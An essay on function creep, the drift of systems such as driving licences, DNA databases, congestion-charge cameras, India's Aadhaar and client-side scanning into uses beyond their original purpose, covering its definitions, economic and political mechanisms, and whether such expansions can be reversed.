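# Function creep: how systems built for one purpose drift into others

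## What function creep means

Function creep is the gradual extension of a system or power beyond the purpose for which people accepted it, without the debate that extension deserves. A database, an identity card, a camera network or a police power is introduced for one purpose and is then given others, usually one at a time and for reasons that seem sensible at the time. The term comes from the study of privacy and surveillance, and security engineers also use it. Arif Kornweitz points out in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, that it has no agreed definition. The competing definitions overlap a good deal but differ on some ordinary cases.

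### The driving licence

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2010), in *Security and Function Creep*, explained the pattern with the American driving licence. Licences began as proof that the holder could drive, and they had little protection against forgery because hardly anyone stood to gain much by forging one. Then bars and liquor stores began to accept them as proof of age, which gave teenagers a reason to alter the birth year so they could buy a drink. Over the following decades licences acquired photographs and tamper-resistant features. By the time a federal law, the Real ID Act, made them a means of checking that the holder is not on a terrorist watch list, they had become a general proof of identity.

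A history like this can cause two separate harms. One is that the people whose information the system holds are exposed to a use they never accepted. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the privacy regulator of the Australian state of Victoria, bases its definition on this harm. According to OVIC's *PAW 2026 Lightning Talk* (2026), function creep arises where people might not have handed over their information, or tolerated an intrusive new practice, had they known what uses would follow. The notice they received at the time doesn't help, because it could list only the uses that existed then.

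The other harm is to people who rely on the system, because nobody secured it for its new use. Schneier thought engineers could handle a deliberate change of use, and often knew not to trust old protections in a new setting. He worried about changes that happen "in the background, without any conscious thought". A network gains functions, and because someone has already declared it secure, no one will pay for another review until attackers have found the weakness.

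Fixing one of these harms does not fix the other. A drinker may be happy to show a licence at the door of a bar that is fooled by forgeries every weekend. A card that is very hard to fake improves security, but more organisations will also want to see it, which increases the holder's exposure.

### The Human Genetics Commission: creep and leap

*Nothing to hide, nothing to fear?* (2009), a review of the police National DNA Database by the British government's advisers on genetics, the Human Genetics Commission, defined function creep as the "progressive expansion of the purposes" of a technology or process beyond those originally envisaged or established for it. The expansion happens gradually, through wider scope or added functions, and usually where the people using the system stand to benefit. The DNA database held the profiles of about five million people at the time, but Parliament had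 never debated setting it up. It grew out of amendments to a law on police powers that predated DNA profiling.

The Commission also said that expansion is easy when nobody has clearly defined or regulated the primary function. The DNA database was an example. The statute allowed its use for "purposes related to the prevention or detection of crime", for investigations and prosecutions, and for identifying the dead. The Commission observed that a potentially very large number of functions could fit this wording. Such a loose purpose gives critics little basis for arguing that a new use falls outside it.

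This definition is neutral. The Commission wrote that function creep "is often beneficial" and had brought real progress in many fields. In its own field, for example, the government had relaxed the law so that the police could search the database to identify victims of terrorist attacks and natural disasters, such as the London bombings of 2005 and the Asian tsunami of 2004. Few people would object to that, but the Commission still called such additions a significant step because they give people a reason to want to be in the database. Almost everyone has an interest in staying out of a database that serves only to identify offenders, but one that also identifies disaster victims can give bereaved families a quick answer. If enough people volunteered and the police accepted them, a criminal investigation database would become a general biometric identity database.

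The Commission used another term, function leap, for an outcome of that sort. In a function leap, a more urgent or important objective takes over the resource and replaces the original use, whereas in function creep the new uses exist alongside the original. The distinction has little to do with speed. A long series of small additions could end in a leap, as the volunteers example suggests, and it might be hard to say when the leap occurred.

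### Koops's definition, term by term

Bert-Jaap Koops, a professor of regulation and technology at Tilburg University, noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep" but none had analysed the concept. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), he proposed defining it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". This definition is narrower than the Commission's in several ways.

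A change is "imperceptibly transformative" when it leaves the system doing something qualitatively different but passes for more of the same. Such a change can happen in full public view. In a summary of the argument for a Tilburg seminar, Koops described it as "insufficiently acknowledged as transformative", which does not require secrecy. Everyone at the bar could see that people were showing driving licences, but nobody remarked that the licence had become a different sort of document.

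"Therewith contestable" means that the change is open to challenge because it transformed the system and nobody treated it as a transformation. Such a change may still be right, and people might approve the new use after holding the debate that was missed.

The phrase "data-processing system" limits what the definition covers. It includes DNA databases, tax registers and camera networks, and also a licensing scheme if one counts the records behind the card, but not a statute or an emergency power, at least on its own. Other writers use the term more broadly. The summary of *Function creep en privacy* (Prins, de Vries and colleagues, 2011), an issue of a Dutch justice ministry journal, applies it to laws, policy instruments and programmes that work out quite differently from what their makers intended. It also counts the linking of two systems that had separate functions, even if neither gains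 a new one. The broader use seems right for legal powers, which can drift in much the same way as databases, though it goes beyond what Koops set out to define.

"Proper activity" is the hardest part. It refers to what a system is supposed to do, which is usually much less than it can do. A clerk who looks up a neighbour in a police database abuses the system without changing its proper activity. If supervisors come to treat such searches as routine, the proper activity has begun to change. But someone has to decide what was proper in the first place, and the possible sources (the statute, the minister's promise, the designers' specification, the understanding of the people who gave their data) may conflict. Kornweitz uses this difficulty to challenge the whole concept, arguing that algorithmic systems are built for repurposing and so have no fixed function to depart from.

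Koops also examined the word "creep", which he noted suggests slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness. The literature was unclear about which of these was the actual complaint. His answer was that people use the pejorative to claim that an apparently straight line has a bend in it, and to demand a debate about the bend. On this account, calling a change function creep does not establish that the new use is harmful. A defender who replies that the new use is beneficial has not yet answered the complaint, because it was about a missing discussion. To answer it, according to a passage from Koops that Kornweitz quotes, those responsible would have to argue that the change fits what the system is supposed to do, and make it more acceptable where necessary.

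The Commission used the term as a description, so it could write of beneficial function creep without contradicting itself, though many privacy advocates would find the phrase odd. *It all happened so slowly* (Dahl and Sætnan, 2009), a study of forensic DNA databases in Norway and in England and Wales, also uses the term descriptively, to mean changes in the use of a technology and especially additions to it. This sense is easier to apply, but it covers nearly every successful technology, so Koops's extra condition, the unacknowledged change of kind, is useful for narrowing it.

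### Neighbouring terms

Mission creep is the most closely related term, and many sources, including the Human Genetics Commission, treat it as a synonym. Writers who distinguish the two use mission creep to describe changes in the aims of an organisation or operation. For example, a peacekeeping force sent to protect food deliveries has undergone mission creep if it ends up fighting a faction, even if its equipment still serves the same function.

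Feature creep occurs when developers keep adding options to a software product until it is bloated, late and confusing. Customers usually suffer most because they get a worse tool, but the tool's purpose may not have changed.

Dual-use technology is suited to both civilian and military ends. A technology can be dual-use from the day it is made, whereas function creep happens over time, as its use changes. A dual-use sensor that stays on a weather station for its whole life has not undergone function creep.

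Innovation is harder to separate from function creep. The legal scholar Corien Prins (2011), in *Function creep*, called function creep "an inherent feature of innovation", but added that it creates risks for privacy and, less obviously, for the quality of data. Koops distinguishes function creep from innovation as a qualitative change that causes concern partly because nobody has properly acknowledged it. For example, a hospital that reuses appointment records to plan staffing has innovated, and so has one that passes them to immigration officers. But only the second has changed what it means to book an appointment, and if it treated that change as a routine data-sharing update, it can fairly be accused of function creep.

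An openly legislated change of purpose ought not to count as function creep, since legislatures are meant to debate such changes. Whether a legislated change counts therefore depends on how open the process was. Data protection law has a similar idea, purpose limitation, which bars organisations from using personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose they stated when collecting it.

### Three test cases

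Suppose a city installs cameras that read number plates, in order to bill drivers who enter the centre.

In the first case, the council proposes that the police also use the cameras to find stolen cars. It publishes the plan, holds hearings and votes in favour. Finding stolen cars is a new purpose, so the Commission's definition covers the change. Koops's does not, because everyone acknowledged that the purpose was changing. If the decision was bad, calling it function creep would add nothing to that criticism.

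In 1988, after public outcry had defeated a proposed national identity card, the Australian government enlarged its tax file number scheme. It promised that only the tax office would use the number, and only for tax. *The Tax File Number Scheme* (Clarke, 1991) describes how the scheme then grew. Parliament had confined the number to "taxation law", but that term covered any Act that the tax commissioner administered. The government could therefore widen the scheme by moving an Act into the commissioner's charge, or by adding a short deeming clause to an unrelated bill, where it was unlikely to attract careful scrutiny. Child support collection was included because the tax office ran it. Other extensions were announced in budget papers, and by 1991 the number applied to virtually every federal benefit and pension. Much of this went through Parliament, but a vote rules out function creep only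 if the people voting can see what they are changing. The expansion still looks like function creep in Koops's sense, because Parliament never faced the question of whether Australia should have a general identification number after all.

In the second case, the city's technicians give the police a login to the plate records under an agreement between the two departments, and nobody outside notices. This is function creep under every definition, and it involves both harms. Drivers who accepted a billing system are now subject to police searches. The police are also relying on readings that were good enough for billing, where the city can refund a driver whose plate was misread, but in a police search the same error can lead to an armed stop. Going unnoticed is not enough to make a new use function creep. If the technicians had used the same records to decide which roads to resurface, that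 use would also have been new and unnoticed, but it probably would not have been a transformation.

The third case is harder to classify. The city extends the charge from the centre to the whole metropolitan area, so the cameras do what they did before, but to perhaps twenty times as many people. The Commission's wording covers this because it includes "incremental enlargements of scope". Koops's wording may not, because the activity is the same unless a record of nearly every car journey in a city differs in kind from a record of who drove downtown. I think it does, and the British DNA database supports that view. Its expansion from offenders to anyone arrested for a recordable offence added people more than functions, yet the Human Genetics Commission concluded that holding innocent people's records fundamentally changes how suspicion and guilt work between citizen and state.

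Some writers prefer a separate name for changes that add no function. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) reserves "function creep" for systems that begin to do more than their designers intended, and uses "drift" for a system that keeps its overall role but tilts towards one side of it. A welfare system that steadily shifts from supporting claimants towards policing them would be an example of drift. The distinction is useful for diagnosis, but in both cases claimants are affected by a change that was never debated.

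### Early use, and Winner's "reverse adaptation"

It is unclear who coined "function creep". The term was in use by September 1991, when Clarke treated it as the popular name for what had happened to the tax file number, which had gained new uses until the scheme served a different purpose. The sociologist Gary Marx had written about creeping surveillance in 1988. "Mission creep" reached American newspapers only in 1993, in columns about the United Nations operation in Somalia, so "function creep" does not seem to have been borrowed from the military phrase. By 2009 the Human Genetics Commission called "function creep" a relatively common term. The Dutch never found a satisfactory translation, and Prins and colleagues judged the nearest candidate, *doelverschuiving* ("goal shift"), not creepy enough.

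The idea predates the term "function creep". In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) described what he called reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". Winner thought that in large technical systems, people do not usually choose a tool for an end they already have in mind and then judge the result against that end. In one of his examples, teachers warned that schools would stop valuing writing because machine-scored examinations could not measure it. He added that a system's original purpose sometimes becomes an obstacle to its growth, and those who run the system then try to change that purpose.

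Reverse adaptation is a change in what people want, while function creep is a change in what a system does. Koops lists reverse adaptation among the concepts related to function creep, and Australia's tax file number suggests how the two might connect. Between 1985 and 1987, the Department of Social Security argued that its own identification scheme was sufficient and that a national identity number would not materially help it against fraud. By 1990, the enhanced tax number existed and the department was pressing for access to it. Clarke does not fully explain this reversal, but the department discovered a need for the number after it became available.

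## Why systems acquire new uses

Many systems acquire new uses because most of what the new use needs has already been paid for. This may partly explain why Australia's welfare department changed its mind about a national identity number. In 1987 such a number would have required a new national scheme, but by 1990 the tax office was already running one.

### The cost of one more search

Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, argued in 2020 that automation was shifting the cost of surveillance from the labour of each search to a one-off investment. He gave the example of British detectives investigating three similar rapes. Ten years earlier, they might have had to pay the phone companies thousands of pounds for lists of the mobile phones near each scene, to find any phone present at all three. By 2020, after the government had spent hundreds of millions of pounds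 and Parliament had passed several laws, the police had databases of phone locations and could do this with a single query.

Having to pay for communications data made British officials ask whether a case justified the expense, according to *Database State* (2009), a survey of government databases by Anderson and five colleagues for the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust. Public bodies made 519,260 requests for this data in 2007, and for each one they had to serve a notice on a phone or internet company and cover its costs. The government was planning a central database that would have removed both steps. *Database State* objected that the intelligence services, which could already watch any person they chose, would then be able to watch the whole population.

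The investment can be large. American police agencies spent $51.7 million on wiretaps in 1993, which Anderson thought was perhaps a good estimate of what the taps were worth to them. A law passed the next year required phone companies to build networks that the police could tap, and implementing it cost over $500 million. Annual wiretap orders nearly tripled between the late 1990s and 2017, though cheaper tapping may not be the only reason, since mobile phones spread over the same years.

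Low cost also creates pressure to use a system before the rules for it are settled. Between about 2016 and 2018, British police forces acquired kiosks that let officers without specialist training copy the contents of a seized phone. Forces that could rarely afford forensic work could now get large amounts of data at little extra cost, and Anderson described huge pressure to use the kiosks before anyone had settled the legal procedures.

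The low marginal cost of a new use helps to explain why people adopt it, but doesn't show how well it works. A search that costs little to run may still find very little. The US National Security Agency's programme for collecting domestic call records cost over $100 million and produced two leads and one significant investigation.

### An invented example

Suppose a city pays 100 for cameras to collect a road charge. Adding police tracking costs another 10, and tracking is worth 40 to the police. (These figures are invented.) If the police had to build the system themselves, they would pay 110 for something worth 40, and the proposal would fail. Once the cameras are up, the police need to pay only 10, so the proposal passes with 30 to spare, even though tracking is no more useful than before.

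More generally, let *F* be the cost of the original system, *c* the cost of adding a use, and *v* the value of that use. Building the system for that use alone is worthwhile only if *v* is greater than *F* + *c*. Once the system exists, adding the use is worthwhile if *v* is greater than *c*. In this city, any use worth between 10 and 110 would not justify building the system but would be worth adding to it.

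This is rational, since the city cannot recover the 100 it has already spent. But the calculation leaves out the drivers' loss of privacy. If that loss is equivalent to 35, tracking has a full cost of 45 and does more harm than good. The 35 is easy to ignore because no department has to budget for it.

The order of the decisions can also hide the real reason for building a system. Suppose the road charge is worth only 90. The cameras then cost more than charging alone is worth, but charging and tracking together are worth 130 and cost 110. A council that plans both uses from the start should ask residents to approve both. If it mentions only the charge, residents don't get to vote on tracking, even though the cameras wouldn't be worth buying without it.

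### Volokh's mechanisms

Costs also affect votes. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the American law professor Eugene Volokh, describes several ways one decision can lead to another. It defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision you might like materially raises the chance that other people will later make one you oppose. This can happen even when the two decisions aren't logically connected and a line between them is easy to draw, because other people may not draw it there.

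His example of lowered cost is a plan to put video cameras on street lamps. In his hypothetical electorate, 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or a permanent archive, and 60% want cameras with both. In each of the last two groups, 30% vote against cameras because they think the cost is too high.

| Proposal | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, from nothing | 42% | Fails |
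| Basic cameras, from nothing | 14% + 42% = 56% | Passes |
| Face recognition and archive, once the cameras are up | 60% | Passes |

The last vote passes because the people who objected to the expense no longer have a reason to oppose the system. Nobody has lied or changed their mind about surveillance, but the voters who wanted only basic cameras have helped bring about the system they opposed. This result depends on the percentages Volokh chose and on the upgrade being free, though neither assumption is far-fetched.

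Besides saving money, a first step can give a government information, tools, experience or legal powers that make the second step easier. If gun owners must register, for example, the police know whose houses to search after a ban, and the register may give them legal grounds for a warrant.

Volokh used the same example to show how a first step can change people's attitudes. Voters who get used to registration may come to see owning a gun as a privilege that the government grants and can withdraw. Small changes can also add up to a major one, because busy people reasonably ignore each minor new rule. A first step can also shift political power. If registration is enough of a nuisance, fewer people will buy guns, and the bloc of voters who oppose a ban will shrink. Volokh thought that only the cost mechanisms were plausible for gun registration, but that the others might matter elsewhere.

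With databases, power is more likely to shift because the number of users grows. The main database of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was open to 80,000 of its own staff, 60,000 people in other departments and more than 445 local authorities, according to the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust. These users would all notice losing access, but the people in the records might never learn who had it. Anderson observed that such a concentrated interest usually prevails over a diffuse one, such as the public's interest in controlling its own information.

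These mechanisms can also work in reverse. In the full version of his article, Volokh noted that gun registration might energise gun owners and make a ban less likely. He said he used hypothetical cases because it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another or whether the second would have happened anyway. In real histories, too, the order of events can suggest a mechanism but seldom proves it.

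### Vague purposes, linked databases and lost safeguards

*Database State* rated six of 46 government databases as broadly lawful (green), 29 as having significant problems (amber) and 11 as almost certainly illegal under human rights or data protection law (red). These were the opinions of known critics working for a trust that funds political campaigns, and a court had ruled on only one of the red systems, the National DNA Database. But the survey shows how databases acquired new uses without anyone planning the overall result. Anderson and his colleagues found no evil intent behind any of the systems, and acknowledged that Parliament had debated and approved many of the initiatives.

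A vague statement of purpose makes expansion easier, as it did for the DNA database. The police strategy for reading vehicle number plates was similarly open-ended, under which forces were to "fully and strategically exploit" the national database. By contrast, the law allowed the television licensing database, which covered more than 29 million addresses, to be used only for administering licences. There were repeated proposals to share it with other parts of government, and Anderson and his colleagues rated it green for as long as they remained unimplemented.

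Linking databases can create a new function even if each database keeps its original purpose. ContactPoint, a planned index of every child in England, was to draw its first records from school, health, child benefit and birth registration data. Its purpose was to show professionals who else was working with a child. *Database State* illustrates the risk with an invented boy, Stephen, who comes into contact with social services because he needs an orthopaedic brace after an operation to remove a bone tumour. His teachers see on ContactPoint that social workers know him, and they expect less of him. Another system then receives data showing that his absent father has been in prison, and predicts that Stephen will offend. The example is deliberately extreme, but the flaw is real, because a record made when a child needs a brace can be misread elsewhere as a sign of a problem family.

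In 2009, when a member of Parliament asked the Department for Work and Pensions about its data matching, the minister replied that the department held no central record of the individual links and that compiling one would cost too much. Without such a record, a department cannot easily check whether a new use fits the original purpose.

Safeguards can also disappear, sometimes by law and sometimes as a side effect of better technology. The Serious Crime Act 2007 gave the Audit Commission, the public spending watchdog, power to match records in search of fraud, and absolved the bodies that supplied them of any breach of confidentiality. The proposed communications database would have removed an unplanned safeguard, the trouble of asking each phone company separately. Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust researchers described a wider change, in which departments that once collected data only when they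 decided to now collected it by default.

Anderson and his colleagues applied the term "function creep" to the Schengen Information System, a European police database of suspects and people barred from entry. They expected creep because the system's replacement would add fingerprints and support investigations as well as alerts, with weak democratic oversight.

### London's congestion-charge cameras

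London began charging drivers to enter the city centre in February 2003, in order to reduce traffic. Cameras read number plates to check who had paid. In 2004 the Metropolitan Police and Transport for London, which runs the scheme, agreed that the police could receive the plate data "solely for the purposes of safeguarding national security", according to the Metropolitan Police's *Third Annual Report to the Home Secretary* (2010). The system most likely acquired this use because the existing cameras lowered its cost. The police could get a record of traffic into central London without buying any cameras themselves.

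Data protection law still prevented a bulk transfer, so the police had to apply for access case by case. On 4 July 2007 the Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, signed a certificate exempting the transfer from parts of that law, which gave anti-terrorism officers the data in real time. She cited the "enduring vehicle-borne terrorist threat to London". Two car bombs had failed to go off in the city centre days earlier, and the Camden New Journal (2007) reported that investigators were already using congestion-charge footage of the cars. The attempted bombings may have made the exemption easier to accept, but they do not explain why the police wanted the data, since the agreement was three years old. The certificate expanded police use of the data by removing a safeguard, which also reduced the work needed for each search.

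The campaign group Liberty and Schneier (2007), in *Function Creep in London Congestion-Charge Cameras*, both called the exemption function creep. Schneier predicted that exceptions for "more routine police matters" would soon follow. The government required the police to report every year on how the arrangement was working, and the Information Commissioner's office, the data protection regulator, welcomed this as some compensation for the exemption. When officials later proposed to extend the certificate, the regulator noted that the reporting had not gone as smoothly as it should have.

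A new certificate extended the arrangement on 16 July 2011. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Fifth Annual Report* (2012), it covered other traffic enforcement cameras outside the charging zone, including those of the Low Emission Zone, which charges the most polluting heavy vehicles across most of Greater London. The official justification, given in a letter sent with the Home Office's *Certificate Issued Under Section 28 of the Data Protection Act 1998*, was that access remained proportionate "for national security purposes only". This looks like a case of people tolerating small changes. The purpose and the recipient stayed the same, so anyone who had accepted the first certificate would have found it awkward to oppose the second, even though it covered a far larger area.

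National security was still the certificate's only purpose in 2011, so by its terms Schneier's prediction had not yet come true. In 2014 the mayor, Boris Johnson, consulted the public on letting the police use the data against ordinary crime. This is a weaker example of function creep in Koops's sense, because the mayor was open about the change of purpose.

The charging system also grew. In 2023 the mayor extended the Ultra Low Emission Zone, which charges older and dirtier vehicles, to all of London to improve air quality. Transport for London's *London-wide ULEZ use of mobile ANPR vehicles DPIA* (2023), a privacy assessment, explains that the larger zone would run on the existing road-charging systems, with camera vehicles filling gaps in the fixed network. Lower cost again encouraged reuse, as did the need to enforce the charge over a wider area. The expansion created more records for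 the police to request, though it did not by itself give them anything new.

### Aadhaar

India's Aadhaar is a twelve-digit number linked to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. The government set up an authority in 2009 to issue the numbers, and the first people received theirs in 2010. The official justification was welfare. Many poor people had no accepted proof of identity, and false or duplicate names on the benefit rolls were diverting money and food. But the number shows only who someone is, so it could be equally useful to a tax inspector or a phone company. The authority intended it as a general means of identification from the start, so the later expansion is harder to describe as a departure from the design, although it did depart from the purpose the public had heard most about.

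In its first years Aadhaar had no statute of its own to limit its use, so the Supreme Court tried to set limits. In August 2015 the court restricted it to food rations and cooking fuel, except for criminal investigations under a court order. Two months later, at the government's request, the court also allowed its use for a rural employment scheme, pensions, a basic banking programme and the provident fund. The government argued that these schemes also helped the poor, and each addition was modest.

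Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in March 2016, when about a billion people already had Aadhaar numbers. The government justified the law as a way to deliver subsidies and benefits to the right people. It introduced the Act as a money bill, which the upper house cannot block. The Act's title referred to subsidies, benefits and services, but Section 57 left the purpose vague by also allowing the state, companies and individuals to use the number to establish identity "for any purpose", under a law or a contract.

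In 2017, the government also told taxpayers to link Aadhaar to their tax numbers, to stop people evading tax by holding several numbers. It told bank customers to link their accounts, to combat money laundering, and mobile phone users to link their SIM cards, to keep criminals and terrorists from getting phones under false names. Lower costs and the linking of databases both helped make these new uses possible. None of these aims would easily have justified taking the fingerprints of a billion people, but the government already had them and needed only to require the link.

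In September 2018 the Supreme Court voted four to one to uphold the use of Aadhaar for welfare and tax. It struck down the compulsory links to bank accounts and phones, and the part of section 57 that let private companies use the system. Justice Chandrachud, dissenting, would have struck down the whole Act because of how Parliament passed it.

Private use returned under a 2019 amendment, which let banks and phone companies offer Aadhaar as a voluntary way to prove identity. The government presented this as a convenience for customers. Rules issued in 2020 allowed other uses in the interest of "good governance", including preventing welfare losses and spreading knowledge. In January 2025 the government opened these rules to private bodies that provide services in the public interest. Its examples included travel, hospitality, health and online shopping. It said the change would promote "ease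 of living" and better access to services.

The 2025 rules are narrower than the old section 57 because a company must apply through a government department and obtain approval. Supporters can fairly say the government has supplied the legal basis the court found missing, while critics can reply that "ease of living" excludes almost nothing. Changed attitudes may now matter more than cost, because people who have used Aadhaar for years at the ration shop and the bank are less likely to object to it at a hotel. The law requires businesses to accept other proof of identity, but a guest with a queue behind them may well choose whatever is quickest.

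## When the warning is a good argument, and what limits the drift

London's cameras and India's Aadhaar both acquired new uses, but that alone doesn't mean a city should refuse the next camera network. Opposing a system because it will drift into other uses is a slippery-slope argument, and many such arguments fail because they jump from the first step to the last. With the steps between filled in, the warning has five premises, and each needs different evidence.

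1. The system can serve other uses at little cost. An engineer can usually check this from the design, by asking what would have to change before the system could do another job.
2. Someone will want those uses. Draft laws, official requests and past demands are good evidence, but a use that critics have merely imagined is not.
3. Existing checks will not stop them. The evidence is the law, who has the power to change it, and how the same checks performed in similar cases.
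4. The expansion will be hard to reverse. Here the best guide is what happened when people tried to reverse similar expansions.
5. The harm of the expansion outweighs the benefit of the original system. This calls for an estimate of both, including how well the original system works.

Let *B* be the benefit of the original use over the system's life, *H* the harm of the feared use after subtracting any good it does, and *p* the amount by which building the system raises the chance of that use. Only the increase counts, because a determined government might build the tool anyway. The warning is a reason to refuse the system if *p* × *H* is greater than *B*. With an invented benefit of 20 and harm of 50, the system would have to raise the chance by more than 40 percentage points. If a court would end the new use halfway through the system's life, the harm falls to 25 and the threshold rises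 to 80 points.

### Client-side scanning

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, so the company that carries it cannot search it for illegal images. Client-side scanning instead searches the message on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption. Supporters usually propose it for finding images of child sexual abuse. In August 2021 Apple announced a version that could have run on more than a billion devices, checking photos that users were uploading to its iCloud storage service.

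Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2024) argued against the technology in *Bugs in our pockets*. The fourteen authors, who include Schneier, first released the paper in 2021. They doubted that scanners would catch many criminals, but much of their argument is a warning about function creep. Landau (2021), one of the fourteen, wrote in a summary also titled *Bugs in Our Pockets* that little prevents anyone from repurposing such a system to look for embarrassing photographs or sensitive political and business discussions.

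The way a scanner works supports the premise that extending it would take little work. A child protection organisation computes a short fingerprint of each known abuse image and gives the company a list of the fingerprints. The scanner does the same for the user's pictures and reports any that match. The matching doesn't depend on what the pictures show, so a government that wanted to find dissidents might only need the list to include images of protest leaders. Searching text or speech would take new software, but phone companies regularly send out updates.

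Any phone that accepts updates carries some of this risk, since its maker could add a scanner later. But building a scanner takes a lot of engineering, and a company that has not built one can tell a court so. In 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, Apple's defence relied partly on the software not existing.

There is also good evidence of demand for wider uses. Abelson and colleagues wrote, "Once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them," and some of the reasons were already public. European governments had been discussing terrorism and organised crime alongside child abuse since 2020. Scanning on companies' own servers had already spread from abuse images to terrorist content. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of fingerprints for terrorist images and videos, using much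 the same method.

The paper's one example of a scanner in wide use is Green Dam, a Chinese program. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also looked for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and according to the paper it reported them to the authorities. The paper states that China required it on all PCs sold from 2009, but the government postponed that order after an outcry, just before it was due to take effect, and later required the program only in schools, internet cafés and other public places. Green Dam is good evidence that one scanner can serve two purposes. It is weaker evidence of function creep, because the makers seem to have included the political terms from launch and misdescribed the product.

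The premise that existing checks will fail is the most disputed. Apple told its critics it would refuse any government demand to add other material. Under its design, an image could go on the list only if child protection organisations in two separate jurisdictions had supplied it, and Apple staff would review a phone's matches once there were thirty. Abelson and colleagues answered that Apple had given way to governments before. It had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store. Two friendly governments could also get around the two-jurisdiction rule by submitting the same images.

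Their more basic answer was that nobody outside can check the list. Possessing abuse images is a crime, so the organisations that compile the list cannot publish them, and a user cannot tell what image a fingerprint represents. A company may intend to refuse other targets and still not know that it has received some. Apple's human reviewers would have been a partial remedy, since anyone who opened a match and saw a protest march would know something was wrong. But this works only while the company is free to act on what its reviewers find, and the paper pointed out that the EU, Britain and Australia already had laws that could compel companies to retarget their scanners. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

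### The European proposal in late 2026

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse. The regulation, often called Chat Control, would let authorities order services to search messages, including encrypted ones. It did not specify a technique, but Abelson and colleagues argued that a service could comply only by scanning messages on users' devices or by giving up end-to-end encryption.

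By June 2026 the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages from scanning, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest of the leaked negotiating papers. They still disagreed about unencrypted messages, which a temporary law allows companies to scan. At least nine governments wanted a permanent law to cover known and new abuse images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Parliament wanted to limit searches to particular users and known images, and to require approval in advance.

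The agreement on encryption then began to look less certain. Reuter (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, that Ireland, which holds the Council presidency, had proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the Council's plans, wrote in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had signed an open letter opposing them. The negotiators aim to finish on 8 December, though at the start of the month they had not settled the main points.

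In these negotiations, the governments' wish to move from known images to new images and then to conversations is further evidence of demand, even within the original aim of protecting children. The checks have a mixed record. Parliament has so far kept encrypted messages out, so a policy decision can offer some protection, but the Irish proposal would weaken that protection within six months of the provisional agreement. A company that sells phones worldwide would also need the checks to hold in countries with much weaker parliaments.

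### Reversing the DNA database

The UK National DNA Database is a useful test of whether expansion is hard to reverse, because people spent more than a decade trying to reverse its growth. When the database opened in 1995, the police had to destroy the sample of anyone acquitted. A 2001 law let them keep it. From April 2004, they could take DNA from anyone aged ten or over arrested for a recordable offence, a category that includes begging and being drunk in public, and keep it indefinitely. By the start of 2010, roughly a million of the 5.1 million people in the database had no conviction, according to Rowlands in *UK*, an article for the civil liberties group Statewatch.

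Two people from South Yorkshire challenged the policy. "S" was eleven when the police arrested him for attempted robbery, and a court later cleared him. Michael Marper's partner had accused him of harassment, but the couple reconciled and prosecutors dropped the case. Both lost in three British courts. On 4 December 2008, in *S and Marper v the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that keeping their DNA breached their right to private life. All seventeen judges agreed and criticised the "blanket and indiscriminate nature" of the power.

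The judgment had little immediate effect. The police chiefs' association told forces that the existing policy stood until Parliament changed it. Rowlands reports that in 2009 the police removed 377 people from the database and added about 487,000. South Yorkshire police granted 83% of removal requests in 2008–09, while Cambridgeshire and Nottinghamshire granted none. Ministers first proposed keeping unconvicted people's profiles for six to twelve years, then settled on six for most adults.

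A new government took office in 2010 and replaced that plan with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. The Act required the police to delete the profiles of most people who had never been convicted, though they could keep some for three to five years if the suspected offence was serious. By 2013, according to the Home Office, the authorities had deleted about 1.77 million profiles of innocent adults and of children, and destroyed about 7.75 million physical samples.

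This was a large reversal, and it counts against the claim that such expansions are permanent. But it required a judgment from an international court, a change of government and a new statute, and it took nearly five years from the judgment. It was also incomplete. The police still take DNA on arrest. The Act also left in place arrest records that the police used to delete but had kept since 2005 so that they could trace people after a DNA match.

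Stopping an expansion before it starts is much quicker. In January 2009 the British government introduced a Coroners and Justice Bill with clauses that would have let ministers authorise the sharing of personal data by order, even where data protection law would otherwise have prevented it. Doctors, lawyers and privacy campaigners objected, and the justice secretary, Jack Straw, withdrew the clauses about two months later, before any data had been shared under them.

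Whether the DNA expansion did more harm than good is a separate question. Between 2007 and 2009 the police added about 1.2 million records, yet yearly matches with crime scenes fell from 41,148 to 31,915. This suggests that adding more people brought little benefit, though it doesn't prove the new profiles were useless, because matches also depend on how many crime scenes the police examine. The burden fell unevenly, as over 30% of Britain's black population over the age of ten had records in the database.

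### Three objections

Showing that a system will acquire new uses does not show that it will cause harm. The DNA database, for example, has been used to identify disaster victims. Abelson and colleagues expected that courts would order client-side scanning to block intimate pictures shared without consent, and they accepted that this could reduce harm to victims. Many people would welcome such a use, so it counts in the scanner's favour unless a critic can show that it would also make censorship easier.

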